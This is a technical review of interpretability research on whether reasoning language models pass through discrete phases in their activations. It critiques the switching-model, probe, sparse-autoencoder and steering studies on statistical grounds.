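| Qwen-14B | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| Llama-8B | 0.088 | 0.039 | 0.116 | 0.042 |

The average gain from switching is 0.080 in the base models and 0.048 in the reasoning models. Reasoning traces were also harder to predict. In Harrasse and colleagues' results at middle layers, switching models reached an average $R^2$ of 0.38 when fitted to and tested on reasoning traces, compared with 0.55 for base-model traces. That left plenty of room for improvement, so the smaller gain is unlikely to be because a linear rule already predicted reasoning traces too well for switching to add much.

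I see no sign that regimes chosen with knowledge of the next activation inflated these gains much.

In shuffled traces, the switching model did worse than the single linear rule by 0.05 to 0.44. Information about the next activation would have helped the model in any order, so its predictions probably relied on the current sentence's regime, which does not predict the next one after shuffling. The gains are therefore likely to be real but small. They were measured against a linear rule, so a smooth nonlinear rule might achieve them too.

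Harrasse and colleagues also swapped the fitted models within each pair. Using the base model's rules on reasoning traces lowered $R^2$ by 25% on average (0.097), while the reverse swap lowered it by 17% (0.096). They infer that reasoning training reorganises dynamics that the base model already has, and that base rules miss part of the result. However, the absolute losses are nearly equal, and the percentages differ because the reasoning models' $R^2$ was lower to begin with.

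### Regimes and stage labels

Unlike Carson and Reisizadeh, Harrasse and colleagues compared their regimes with stage labels. They defined the stages by hand and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model, label the sentences of GSM8K traces. They give no figure for how well its labels match human labels.

In the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B, one regime contained 78% of the sentences labelled as managing uncertainty and 68% of those labelled as self-checking. Llama-8B had a similar regime. In Qwen-14B, these two kinds of sentences fell mostly into separate regimes. All three models had a regime that contained most of the final answers, while sentences that set up or planned the solution were spread more widely.

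These percentages come without a chance-corrected score such as NMI. If one regime covered 70% of all sentences, finding 78% of the uncertain ones in it would mean little. But Qwen-1.5B used an effective 4.8 regimes on GSM8K, so probably no single regime dominates, and the match looks well above chance.

The cause of the match is less clear. Uncertain sentences have a distinctive vocabulary and final answers come at the end, so wording and position could account for the clearest cases. But sentences that set up a problem also have a typical position, and they did not collect in one regime, so position can't be the only influence. Qwen-14B separated doubt from checking, and Harrasse and colleagues suggest from this that larger models develop more specialised machinery for self-monitoring. But Qwen-14B also had more regimes on GSM8K (an effective 6.6), and this finer division could itself explain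 the separation.

### Changing the regimes

The first of three interventions changes only the fitted model. Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted rules unchanged but randomly reassigned them among the regimes, 50 times per fit. Predictions became much worse, especially in later layers, which the researchers took as evidence that the regimes are distinct modes. But any fitted mixture would also predict worse after this shuffling, as the smooth curve did, because least squares gives each regime the rule with the smallest error on its own sentences.

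The second intervention, which they call policy transplantation, alters the base model while it writes. Every 20 tokens, the procedure is as follows.

1. Pass the base model's current activation through the reasoning model's encoder and find the nearest regime.
2. Look up the most likely next regime in the reasoning model's transition matrix.
3. Calculate how the predicted next activation would change if that regime were almost certain to come next.
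4. Convert the change back into the base model's activation space and add it, scaled to a set length.

Harrasse and colleagues tested this on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, it got eight more attempts at each. The share of problems with at least one correct answer, called pass@8, was 0.60 on GSM8K, 0.24 on MATH-500 and 0.22 on SVAMP for Qwen-1.5B. For Llama-8B, it was 0.46 on GSM8K, 0.33 on MATH-500 and 0.28 on MMLU-Pro. They list the unsteered score as zero in every case.

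That zero comes from how Harrasse and colleagues selected the problems. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, and has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts. If every selected problem had the same chance of success per attempt, a 3% chance would give a pass@8 of 0.22 without steering, and an 11% chance would give 0.60. Harrasse and colleagues report no fresh unsteered attempts on these problems, so nobody can tell how much steering helped. They also report no attempts with random steering, which would be needed to tell whether the regimes contributed to any improvement.

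Two details of the procedure make random steering an especially important comparison. First, the most likely next regime in a persistent chain is usually the current one, so step 2 will mostly keep the base model in its current regime and won't often lead it through the reasoning model's sequence of regimes. Second, the procedure acts at the last layer. If it changes that layer's output, as such hooks normally do, the altered vector goes only to the matrix that scores the next token, and the intervention would only change the odds for one token in twenty. An occasional unexpected word might well rescue a failing attempt, whatever the direction of the steering.

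A test of claim 7 would also need to measure whether pushing the model into the regime that holds most of the self-checking makes it check more, which accuracy alone can't show. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to this on the same Llama pair in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They found a direction in the base model's activations that, when added to the distilled model's activations, makes the distilled model backtrack. This supports the view that reasoning training reuses structure the base model already had. But the result doesn't require discrete regimes, because activations can vary continuously along a direction.

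The third intervention, PrefixGuard, uses the regimes to choose between attempts. Harrasse and colleagues estimated from past outcomes which regimes tend to appear in failed traces. PrefixGuard starts four attempts, stops them at a quarter of the token budget and scores them, partly by how much time each spent in those regimes. It then continues the best one, adds some restarts and picks a final answer. It was more accurate in 11 of 12 settings than self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points.

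The evidence for this gain is thin. PrefixGuard was tested on the same hard sets, which have 18 to 50 problems each. The largest gain, 12.5 points, is for Qwen-14B on 21 SVAMP problems, where the baseline's standard deviation was 21.7 points. The reported set sizes may not be exact, because PrefixGuard scored 91.7% on a set of 18 problems with no variation between runs, and no whole number of correct answers out of 18 gives that percentage. Eleven wins in twelve are still hard to dismiss as luck. But the score combines several ingredients, and Harrasse and colleagues don't report how well it works without the regimes, so a continuous measure of how a trace is going might do just as well.

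### Why reinforcement learning might favour persistence

Harrasse and colleagues suggest why regimes might last longer after reasoning training. Ordinary pretraining scores a model on each next token, so it doesn't directly reward sticking to a strategy. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers rewards the whole trace. If abandoning a strategy halfway usually spoils the answer, this training should favour completing it.

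They formalise this with a controller that chooses among $K$ strategies at each step. $V_i$ is the reward it can expect from following strategy $i$, and it chooses strategies with probability proportional to $e^{V_i/\beta}$, where a small $\beta$ makes it pick the best one more reliably. Suppose that continuing with the current strategy beats every alternative by at least $\gamma$, except in a fraction $\delta$ of situations. The average probability of continuing is then at least

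$$\frac{1-\delta}{1+(K-1)e^{-\gamma/\beta}}.$$

With five strategies, no exceptions and $\gamma/\beta = 3$, this is 0.83, close to the persistence in the reasoning models.

The result follows if continuing is usually the better choice, but that assumption is the point in dispute. Rewards for correct answers could also favour switching, since a model that stops to check its work will catch some of its errors. The ThinkARM study found that frequent loops between exploring and monitoring most distinguish the text of reasoning traces from that of ordinary answers. The argument also fits the experiments poorly, because three of the four reasoning models are distilled, so reinforcement learning could affect them only through R1's text.

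Harrasse and colleagues tracked this kind of imitation directly by training Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 traces from R1 and fitting regimes at several points during training. They updated only a small set of added weights. In the first quarter of training, the effective number of regimes rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500. Transition structure peaked around the middle of training and then partly fell back. Persistence fell over the run, which Harrasse and colleagues suggest might change with longer training or with updates to all the weights. The fall could also be due to the growing number of regimes, since dividing the same trajectory more finely makes each regime shorter.

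## A search that found no phases, compared with the two that did

Gupta and Kumar fitted switching models to the activations of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and concluded that its reasoning is a "continuous dynamical process" with no discrete phases. Harrasse and colleagues used the same kind of statistical model on the same network and reported persistent regimes. These conclusions contradict each other, but most of the measurements behind them could all be correct.

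Gupta and Kumar presented their work at ICML in 2026, and only the abstract appears to be public. It gives numbers for the main results but omits how they divided the traces into steps, who or what labelled the phases, and how many phases there were.

### The design and the results

Gupta and Kumar used 997 traces on problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They recorded the residual stream at layer 16 of the model's 32 layers and looked for phases in several ways.

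A boundary diagnostic tested whether activations shift where one labelled phase ends and the next begins. A "variance-discrimination" analysis tested whether the directions that PCA ranks highest also best separate the phases. Another analysis fitted switching models under three experimental conditions, with various settings, and compared the resulting regimes with the labelled phases.

| Question | Result |
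|---|---|
| Do activations shift at phase boundaries? | Slightly: $d = -0.293$ on the second principal component, $p = 8.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Does PCA favour directions that separate phases? | No: $\rho = -0.025$, $p = 0.78$ |
| Do the regimes match the phases? | No: NMI at most 0.005 in every condition |
| Do the regimes follow position in the trace? | Yes: $\chi^2 = 2343$, $p \approx 0$ |
| Do the regimes follow the type of token? | Yes: $\chi^2 = 293$, $p < 10^{-44}$ |

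Spearman's $\rho$ compares two rankings and is 0 when they are unrelated. The $\chi^2$ statistic measures how far the counts in a table are from those expected if its rows and columns were unrelated.

### How much the boundary shift can tell us

A Cohen's $d$ of 0.293 is small (the minus sign only gives the direction). For two normal distributions with equal spread, the overlap and the accuracy of the best single cut are

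$$\text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi(-|d|/2) = 0.88, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi(|d|/2) = 0.56,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. An analyst who used this component to guess which group an activation came from would be right 56% of the time, when a coin would be right 50% of the time. On the AUROC scale, the shift is worth 0.58. Jeong and colleagues got 0.72 for operation labels from position alone, in a different model.

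The tiny p-value only means that the shift is unlikely to be exactly zero. If it came from an ordinary t-test, it implies that Gupta and Kumar had about 460 observations in each of two equal groups, or about 230 at boundaries if the comparison group was much larger. Either figure is less than one boundary for every two traces. They may have tested a sample, or their labelling may have produced very few boundaries. The latter would be surprising, because stage labels in reasoning traces usually switch back and forth many times.

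A weak shift along one direction is also compatible with a large overall difference between the phases. If 40 independent directions each shifted by 0.293, the combined separation would be $0.293 \times \sqrt{40} = 1.85$, and a classifier using all of them would be right 82% of the time. The result rules out a large shift on the second principal component but gives little information about the other 4,095 directions in the model's residual stream.

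The result also depends on how activations are compared. Suppose Gupta and Kumar compared activations before and after each boundary and pooled all the boundaries. Suppose also that the activation along some direction averages 0 during planning and 2 during checking, with a standard deviation of 1 within each phase. Moving from planning to checking then raises the average activation by 2, and moving back lowers it by 2. In a trace that alternates between the phases, these changes cancel and the pooled $d$ is close to 0, even though a single threshold at 1 would identify the phase 84% of the time.

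If they instead compared boundary sentences with all other sentences, the shift could come from opening words such as "Wait" or "So".

Misplaced boundaries would also weaken the measured shift. If the label changes two sentences late, the sentences on either side of the labelled boundary belong to the same phase and show no shift. If half the boundaries were misplaced like this, the measured shift would be about half the true one.

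This is why the origin of the labels matters. Li and colleagues published an annotation guidebook with their hand-labelled sentences, so another group can see what counts as Plan or Verify and apply the same rules. There is no comparable account of the phases that Gupta and Kumar's switching models failed to find.

### The failure to match the phases

The NMI result is stronger, because ordinary labelling errors can't easily explain it. Suppose a trace had two equally common phases, the regimes matched them perfectly, and a quarter of the labels were wrong. The NMI would still be about 0.19, nearly forty times the highest value that Gupta and Kumar found. With two phases and two regimes, an NMI of 0.005 means guessing the phase from the regime would be right about 54% of the time.

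So either the labels were close to arbitrary, or the labelled phases were real and the switching models missed them. Trying several conditions and settings makes it less likely that one unlucky fit caused the failure.

But a switching model's regimes need not match the phases if something else explains more of the variation. Suppose that digits and words lie six standard deviations apart along one direction, planning and checking lie two apart along another, and both phases contain the same mix of digits and words. A classifier trained on the phase labels would be right 84% of the time, but a two-regime switching model would assign one regime to digits and the other to words, so its NMI with the phases would be zero.

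With four regimes, it could capture both distinctions. If the various settings included larger numbers of regimes, they would partly answer this objection.

Gupta and Kumar may have treated each token as a step, since they were interested in token types, and this could make the problem worse. A phase of ten sentences, at twenty tokens each, would then last for 200 steps, which needs a persistence of 0.995, while the type of token changes every few steps. A model fitted to individual tokens would probably capture the changes in token type first, because they are faster and larger.

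### Regimes that follow position and token type

Of the three groups, only Gupta and Kumar report checking whether their regimes are associated with position. They found an association, as one would expect if the regimes were dividing up a continuous drift, which gives some support to the worry about position in the other two studies. The regimes' association with token type similarly supports the worry about wording.

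It is hard to say how strong either association is, because $\chi^2$ grows with the amount of data. The phases and the two alternatives also have different yardsticks, NMI for the phases and $\chi^2$ for the alternatives. For weak associations, the two are related by

$$\text{NMI} \approx \frac{\chi^2}{2N \ln 4}$$

if the steps fall evenly into four regimes on one side and four categories on the other, with $N$ steps in total. The abstract does not give $N$, but a few plausible values show how much depends on it:

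| Steps per trace | Total steps | NMI with position | NMI with token type |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 5 | 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.021 |
| about 30 | 30,000 | 0.028 | 0.0035 |
| about 100 | 100,000 | 0.0085 | 0.0011 |

If each step were a sentence, 30 to 100 steps per trace would be realistic for this model. The regimes' association with token type would then be below an NMI of 0.005, and Gupta and Kumar treat values up to 0.005 as a categorical failure for phases. Even the association with position would be modest. If each step were a token instead, both associations would be weaker still.

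The p-values are also too small. An ordinary $\chi^2$ test treats every step as an independent observation, but neighbouring steps have almost the same position and often share a regime. A few long runs can therefore be counted as hundreds of independent observations.

Position may still help explain the regimes, but most of what determines them may be something other than phase, position or token type. Gupta and Kumar could settle this by reporting NMI for all three.

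### From failed recovery to continuity

Gupta and Kumar report that their switching models failed, and conclude that reasoning is continuous and that methods built on discrete phases will "systematically underfit" the activations. That conclusion requires a comparison with a smooth model, but they don't report one.

Their own evidence also leaves room for a third possibility besides phases and smooth drift. Activations could jump with every token, depending mostly on whether it is a number, a word or a symbol, without settling into a lasting mode. Regimes that follow token type are a small piece of evidence for such discrete but short-lived structure.

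An earlier paper by the same pair is awkward for a literal reading of "continuous". Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, monitored Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, while it solved mathematics problems. At each token they calculated the cosine similarity between the current activation and the previous one:

$$c_t = \frac{h_t \cdot h_{t-1}}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

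They called it a "phase shift" when $c_t$ fell below −0.6, meaning the two vectors point more than 127 degrees apart. If the model was also uncertain about the next token, their procedure deleted the latest token, added a correction to the activation and had the model generate again. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 28.8% to 44.0%.

These reversals are momentary, so they are not phases in the sense of lasting modes, and the two papers do not strictly contradict each other. But a path that can reverse from one token to the next is not smooth at that scale, so any claim of continuity has to be about longer stretches, such as sentences or paragraphs, or about averages over many tokens.

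The reversals were also a poor guide to what was happening in the reasoning. Of those that occurred while the model was confident about its next token, 78% came during correct reasoning. Of the problems the full detector flagged, 78% ended in a wrong answer, but the unaided model got 71% of MATH-500 wrong. An abrupt change in the activations may have an ordinary cause, such as a repeated token.

The earlier paper also shows why results from a single layer are weak evidence. Gupta and Kumar measured how well the sharpest reversal in a response predicted a wrong final answer at each of the 32 layers. The AUC was 0.718 at layer 14 and 0.652 at layer 16. They still intervened at layer 16, because the same intervention at layer 14 gave an accuracy of only 29.2%. It may have worked so much better at layer 16 because they had calibrated the corrections there. A signal about phases could similarly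 be clearer a few layers away from the one they examined.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B contains at least one abrupt change that a linear method can detect. *reasoning residual stream shift* reports that a single direction separates thinking from answering at nearly every layer, and that activations switch sides sharply where the answer begins. This boundary would be a useful test of Gupta and Kumar's method. If a switching model given the whole response, including the final answer, missed the boundary, its failure to find subtler phases would be very little evidence against them.

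Other researchers have used labels to find directions for individual kinds of reasoning in this model, as in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). This is weak evidence for phases, since activations can vary continuously along a direction, but it is some reason to think there was something related to the stages to find.

### The three studies side by side

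The three groups all fitted switching models to hidden activations, but they differed in almost every other choice.

| | Carson and Reisizadeh | Harrasse and colleagues | Gupta and Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Eight ordinary chat models | Four pairs of base and reasoning models | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| Unit of text | Sentence | Sentence, at its last token | Not stated |
| Layer | Final | Last layer for the three smaller pairs in the main table, middle layers in other tests | 16 of 32 |
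| Projection | 40 principal components of the jumps | Contrastive encoder, with PCA as an alternative | PCA in the diagnostics, not stated for the switching models |
| Baseline | One linear rule, plus a GRU in the belief study | One linear rule | Not stated |
| Yardstick of success | $R^2$ on held-out activations | Persistence, transition structure and gain in $R^2$ | NMI with labelled phases |
| Control for position | None | None | Regimes tested against position |

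Of the three groups, only Gupta and Kumar checked for position, and only the other two reported a comparison of predictions. No one has published a fit to a reasoning model that was tested both ways.

A fourth study, Abbas's *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, also uses a switching model. It fixes three modes in advance, called Normal, Insight and Backtrack, and tracks them through the scores that a separate reward model gives to each step. This can help predict whether reasoning is going well, but it is not evidence for or against phases in the reasoning model, because it uses no activations and assumes the number of modes.

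### One model and two questions

Harrasse and colleagues mainly asked whether the regimes last, follow each other in a structured way, and help to predict the next activation. Gupta and Kumar asked whether the regimes match phases that someone had already labelled. A set of regimes can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

For example, the straight line of thirty sentences, cut into three blocks of ten, had regimes with a persistence of 0.93. If the text alternated between planning and computing at every sentence, each block would contain five sentences of each kind. Knowing the regime would then not help predict the stage, and the NMI would be exactly 0. Conversely, if the activations jumped between two points each time the text switched, the regimes would match the labels perfectly but never last for more than one sentence.

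So the distilled Llama could have persistent regimes that slightly improve prediction but are unrelated to planning or checking. If these regimes followed position, they would explain both the persistence that Harrasse and colleagues found and the association that Gupta and Kumar found. Position can't be the full explanation, since some trajectories in the first study returned to earlier regimes, but a mixture of position and other slow changes in the text would be enough.

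The studies do conflict on one point. In this same Llama, one of Harrasse and colleagues' regimes held most of the sentences about uncertainty and self-checking. By a rough calculation, that pattern should produce a higher NMI than Gupta and Kumar found. Suppose there are five stages and five equally used regimes, one stage makes up a tenth of the sentences, and 70% of that stage falls in a single regime. If the other stages are unrelated to the regimes, the NMI is about 0.04, eight times Gupta and Kumar's maximum.

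Differences in method could explain this gap. Harrasse and colleagues kept only the last token of each sentence, which removed much of the variation in token type that Gupta and Kumar's regimes could have reflected. They also used an encoder that favours slow changes. They labelled simpler problems from GSM8K, where a doubtful sentence may stand out more, and their labels may mark different things from Gupta and Kumar's phases. Any of these differences could make a weak match undetectable, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

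The match might also disappear after controlling for wording. Both studies would then be evidence that the regimes contain little information about phases beyond what is in the text.

### Agreement about principal components

Despite their opposite conclusions, Gupta and Kumar agree with Harrasse and colleagues that PCA is a poor basis for finding phases. Harrasse and colleagues found that PCA gave fragmented, short-lived regimes, while Gupta and Kumar found that a direction's rank in PCA has almost no relation to how well it separates their phases.

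PCA could miss a clear phase. Suppose activations vary with the topic of the problem along one direction, with a standard deviation of 10. Along another direction, the averages for planning and checking are 4 apart, and the standard deviation within each phase is 1. The variance is then 100 along the topic direction and 5 along the phase direction. An analyst who keeps only one component will keep the topic and discard a direction that identifies the phase 98% of the time.

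Gupta and Kumar's claim that PCA "systematically discards" the phase signal is stronger than their correlation $\rho$ supports. If it did, the directions with the most variance would be the worst at separating phases, and $\rho$ would be clearly negative. A value near zero means that PCA keeps the useful directions about as often as chance would.

If Gupta and Kumar used the standard test, the reported $\rho$ and p-value imply that the ranking covered roughly 125 components. Keeping the top 40 would then retain about a third of the useful components on average. With so few components, the data are compatible with a true correlation from about −0.20 to 0.15.

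Moreover, the one boundary shift they quote is on the second principal component, which PCA would almost always keep. Some of the signal therefore remains after the projection, but that part is weak.

These results weaken the conclusion that there are no phases. If PCA loses much of the phase signal, a switching model fitted after PCA is unlikely to find phases, and its failure is partly due to the projection. The finding that PCA loses this signal also presupposes that the signal exists. If Gupta and Kumar fitted their switching models to the same principal components, they have shown at most that PCA combined with a switching model doesn't recover their labels at layer 16.

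Carson and Reisizadeh's version of PCA has a further disadvantage. They applied it to the jumps between sentences, so it tends to discard the slow alternation that a lasting phase would produce. For example, a direction that alternates between −2 and 2, switching once every ten sentences, has a variance of 4 but an average squared jump of only 1.6, since nine jumps in ten are zero. A direction that takes an unrelated random value at each sentence, also with a variance of 4, has an average squared jump of 8. PCA on the activations would rank the two directions equally, while PCA on the jumps would rank the random one much higher.

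The contrastive encoder has the opposite bias, towards slow changes of any kind, including changes in position. A projection trained on stage labels would avoid both problems if the analyst tested it on new traces and controlled for wording and position. It could show how much information about the stages the activations contain, but it would also succeed if the activations changed gradually from one stage to the next.

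## Kinds of reasoning step located in the activations

Researchers can also test whether a model has a checking mode by starting from the text. They sort the sentences of a trace by kind, look for each kind in the activations, and often try to make the model produce more or less of it. These experiments mostly work. Most of them concern units smaller than a phase, although some papers present the results as stages or phases of reasoning.

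### Behaviours and phases

A *behaviour* is a kind of step, such as recalling a formula, doubting a result or backtracking (dropping one approach for another). It can last a single sentence and recur many times. A phase must persist and affect how the model processes the steps within it, so that the model processes a calculation differently when checking an answer than when first working one out. In the invented trace for 17 × 24, "Wait, that sum looks off" is a behaviour. A checking phase would also have to cover the next sentence, even though that sentence is mostly arithmetic, like the original computation.

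Most experiments on behaviours treat each sentence separately. The analyst records an activation per sentence, labels it, and then trains a classifier or averages the activations that share a label. Shuffling the sentences after recording would destroy any phases but leave the classifier's accuracy and the averages unchanged. So these results can show that labelled kinds have different activations (claim 1), but not that the differences last (claim 3).

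Li and colleagues' SAT study labels both sentences and paragraphs, which would allow a more direct test. Some Implement sentences belong to Verify paragraphs and others don't. A classifier trained only on the activations of Implement sentences could test whether the two groups are distinguishable after controlling for wording and position. If they are, the model carries some lasting information that it is checking, although that information might still be a matter of degree. None of the studies below reports this comparison.

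### What a probe can separate

Jeong and colleagues' *probes* (classifiers that read activations) identified eight operations better than word counts did. When they compared only spans from similar positions in the trace, using five position bins, the average AUROC stayed between 0.916 and 0.973, so position doesn't explain the result. Probes for Qwen3-8B also scored 0.938 and 0.948 on two benchmarks they weren't trained on.

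The probes could identify an operation even when the model had carried it out incorrectly. In Qwen3-8B traces with incorrect answers, they scored 0.955 on spans with factual errors and 0.971 on matched spans without them. Part of the signal comes from earlier text. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the activation at that token became less typical of the span's operation. In the middle layers the signal was spread fairly evenly across a span, whereas in early layers most of it was concentrated at a few cue words.

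This is good evidence that the model represents the local function of its text. Jeong and colleagues describe the operations as local spans that can recur anywhere in a trace, and don't present the result as evidence of phases.

A probe can also score well when there is no gap between the operations. Suppose activations are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the chance of a reader calling a sentence "checking" equals its position on the line. Neither the activations nor the labels have a boundary, but a probe that reads off the position still gets an AUROC of about 0.83. If readers instead agree to call everything above 0.5 "checking", the probe gets a perfect score on the same activations.

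Bell-shaped groups can overlap more than their scores suggest, too. For two normal distributions with equal spread,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2}),$$

where $d$ is again Cohen's d. Qwen3-8B's average of 0.937 corresponds to $d = 2.16$. If the two groups are equally common, the density halfway between them is then 98% of its highest value. An analyst who plotted the sentences without colouring them by label would see one broad hump, so a crowded middle (which would refute claim 2) is compatible with an excellent probe.

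As a check, Jeong and colleagues replaced their trained projection with PCA, keeping 128 components, and the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.938. Harrasse and colleagues found PCA a poor basis for phases, as did Gupta and Kumar, but PCA with 128 components apparently loses little information about short operations.

### Categories found without labels

Probes depend on labels chosen beforehand. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for categories in the activations first and named them afterwards. They studied nine reasoning models: four distilled from R1, four from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, which was trained only by reinforcement learning, and QwQ-32B, which was trained both ways.

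They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that approximates each activation by adding up a few vectors from a learned dictionary. If $w_i$ are the dictionary vectors and $z_i$ their strengths, the approximation is

$$\hat x = b + \sum_{i \in \text{top 3}} z_i\, w_i.$$

For each model, Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations within every sentence of its answers to 12,102 exam questions, which gave about 430,000 sentences. Each dictionary had between 5 and 50 vectors, and each sentence could use at most three of them. OpenAI's o4-mini then read 200 sentences from each category and named the function they served.

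o4-mini's names for the categories look much like the hand-made stage labels. For the smallest ORZ model, they include "Arithmetic Computation", "Symbol and Term Definitions" and "Answer Declarations", but also "Legal Findings and Conclusions", which partly describes a subject. When a person independently named 15 categories from another model, 8 names matched o4-mini's and 6 partly matched. The person tended to describe the content, as in "Calculate physical properties", where o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Because o4-mini was prompted to name a cognitive function, it may have given one to categories that were really about topics.

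The data don't determine the number of categories either. Quality scores rose with the size of the dictionary and levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories, and the number finally chosen ranged from 5 to 15 depending on the model. Scores would level off in the same way if the activations formed a continuum, as the curved example showed for switching models.

Venhoff and colleagues retrained one 15-category autoencoder from five random seeds and matched the categories between runs. On average, 93% of the matched pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the mean similarity was 0.886. How strongly this supports recovery (claim 4) depends on how similar unmatched categories are. An appendix reports that different categories within an autoencoder typically had similarities near 1.0. If that were true of this autoencoder, almost any pairing would pass the 0.7 threshold. The lower mean suggests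 that its categories are less alike than that. The pass rate for randomly paired categories would show how much of the 93% to expect by chance.

In their main experiment, they used the categories to steer a base model. They fed the reasoning model's traces to its base model and found the tokens at which the base model would have written something else. At each of these tokens, the autoencoder assigned a category based on the reasoning model's activation. They then trained one steering vector per category, along with a small network that sets its strength, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token.

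In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text. Whenever the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activation selects a category and the hybrid adds that category's vector. Here is the accuracy on MATH-500 for five of the nine pairs:

| Reasoning model | Its training | Base alone (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
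| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 |

Across three benchmarks, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap for the ORZ models. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, which matches its table only if QwQ counts as one of them. The four distilled models alone average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their steering vectors may capture the changes from distillation less well than those from reinforcement learning.

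Unlike the transplantation experiment by Harrasse and colleagues, this one has an unsteered baseline and random controls. In two ORZ pairs, the full procedure closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. So the categories affect behaviour in different ways, which is good support for a version of claim 7 about behaviours.

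For the distilled Llama, however, the procedure closed essentially none of the gap. The dispute about phases centres on this model, and the result is a reason to doubt that the earlier transplantation depended much on its regimes.

The hybrid can also work without lasting modes. It chooses a category afresh at every disagreement, and in the ORZ models it steers only about 5% to 12% of tokens. A lasting state could still be guiding these choices, because the reasoning model has processed the whole trace so far when it makes each one. Venhoff and colleagues report how often each category is active, but not how long it stays active. Some of the choices may also be hints about wording, since the reasoning model's activation at that token already contains a prediction of the next word. One vector could easily encode "Wait", although, as Venhoff and colleagues point out, a dozen vectors can't encode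 the answer to a mathematics problem.

### When sparse methods make categories look cleaner

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a larger autoencoder, with 2,048 dictionary vectors, on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. They recorded the activation at the end of each reasoning step on 500 mathematics problems, and GPT-5 labelled the steps as reflection, backtracking or other. In a two-dimensional plot, the dictionary vectors most active for reflection and for backtracking clustered in small regions. The two behaviours overlapped, however, so the plot mainly separated them from everything else.

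Each point in that plot is a dictionary vector, not a sentence. A sentence is a mixture of several vectors in varying amounts, so sentences can completely fill the space between two well-separated vectors, just as a painter can mix any orange from red and yellow.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theorem that such an autoencoder recovers the true directions of behaviour if each step uses only a few directions and any direction in use has at least some minimum strength. These conditions assume that behaviours are either absent or clearly present, so the theorem can't be used as evidence that behaviours are discrete.

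*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that sparsity can make reasoning look more uniform than it is. Suppose a reasoning activation has one stable component of strength 1, plus variation of the same total size spread evenly over 100 other directions, each with a typical strength of only 0.1. A method that keeps the few strongest components will keep the stable one and discard most of the variation. If part of the discarded variation is gradual change along the trace, the remaining categories will look more like separate modes.

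### Steering by degrees

Steering is the closest thing to a causal test in this literature, and most steering work concerns a single behaviour. In *SEAL* (2025), Chen and colleagues sorted the paragraphs of a trace into execution, reflection and transition thoughts and found them clearly separable in the activations. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues labelled the paragraphs by keyword. A paragraph starting with "Wait" counts as reflection, one starting with "Alternatively" counts as transition, and one that matches no rule counts as execution. Some of the separation must therefore come from wording.

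SEAL's steering vector is the average activation of execution thoughts minus the average of the other two kinds. Adding it at every paragraph break makes the model reflect and change approach less often, and Chen and colleagues report shorter traces and higher accuracy. They use the same vector throughout, so the method doesn't require identifying where the model is in its reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues could likewise suppress or amplify self-checking. In their example, the model gave the same correct answer each time but made fewer or more remarks about checking. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* reports similar control over backtracking and expressions of uncertainty in the distilled R1 models.

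Ward and colleagues got their strongest backtracking vector for the distilled Llama from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The base model's version of the vector induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own version, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack. The vector didn't directly raise the score of words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that the reasoning model has learned to use.

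This direction was present to varying degrees throughout the trace and predicted backtracking poorly, with both false positives and false negatives, so it doesn't behave like the marker of a mode. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that add up. They also found that random noise made the model write "Wait" more often, though their vector had a much larger effect.

They report that the vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. This pattern fits a continuous process as well as a switch with a threshold, because the model has to convert its activations into word probabilities. If the log-odds of writing "Wait" start at −5 and rise by 1 for each unit of the vector's strength, the probability is 0.7% at strength 0, 5% at strength 2, and 50% at strength 5.

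A real switch can look gradual in the same way. Suppose the model starts checking whenever some quantity exceeds 2, and the quantity is normally distributed across sentences with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Steering that adds 1, 2 or 3 to it will raise the share of checking sentences from 2% to 16%, 50% or 84%. This share rises smoothly even though each sentence switches abruptly, so a dose-response curve averaged over many sentences fits either view.

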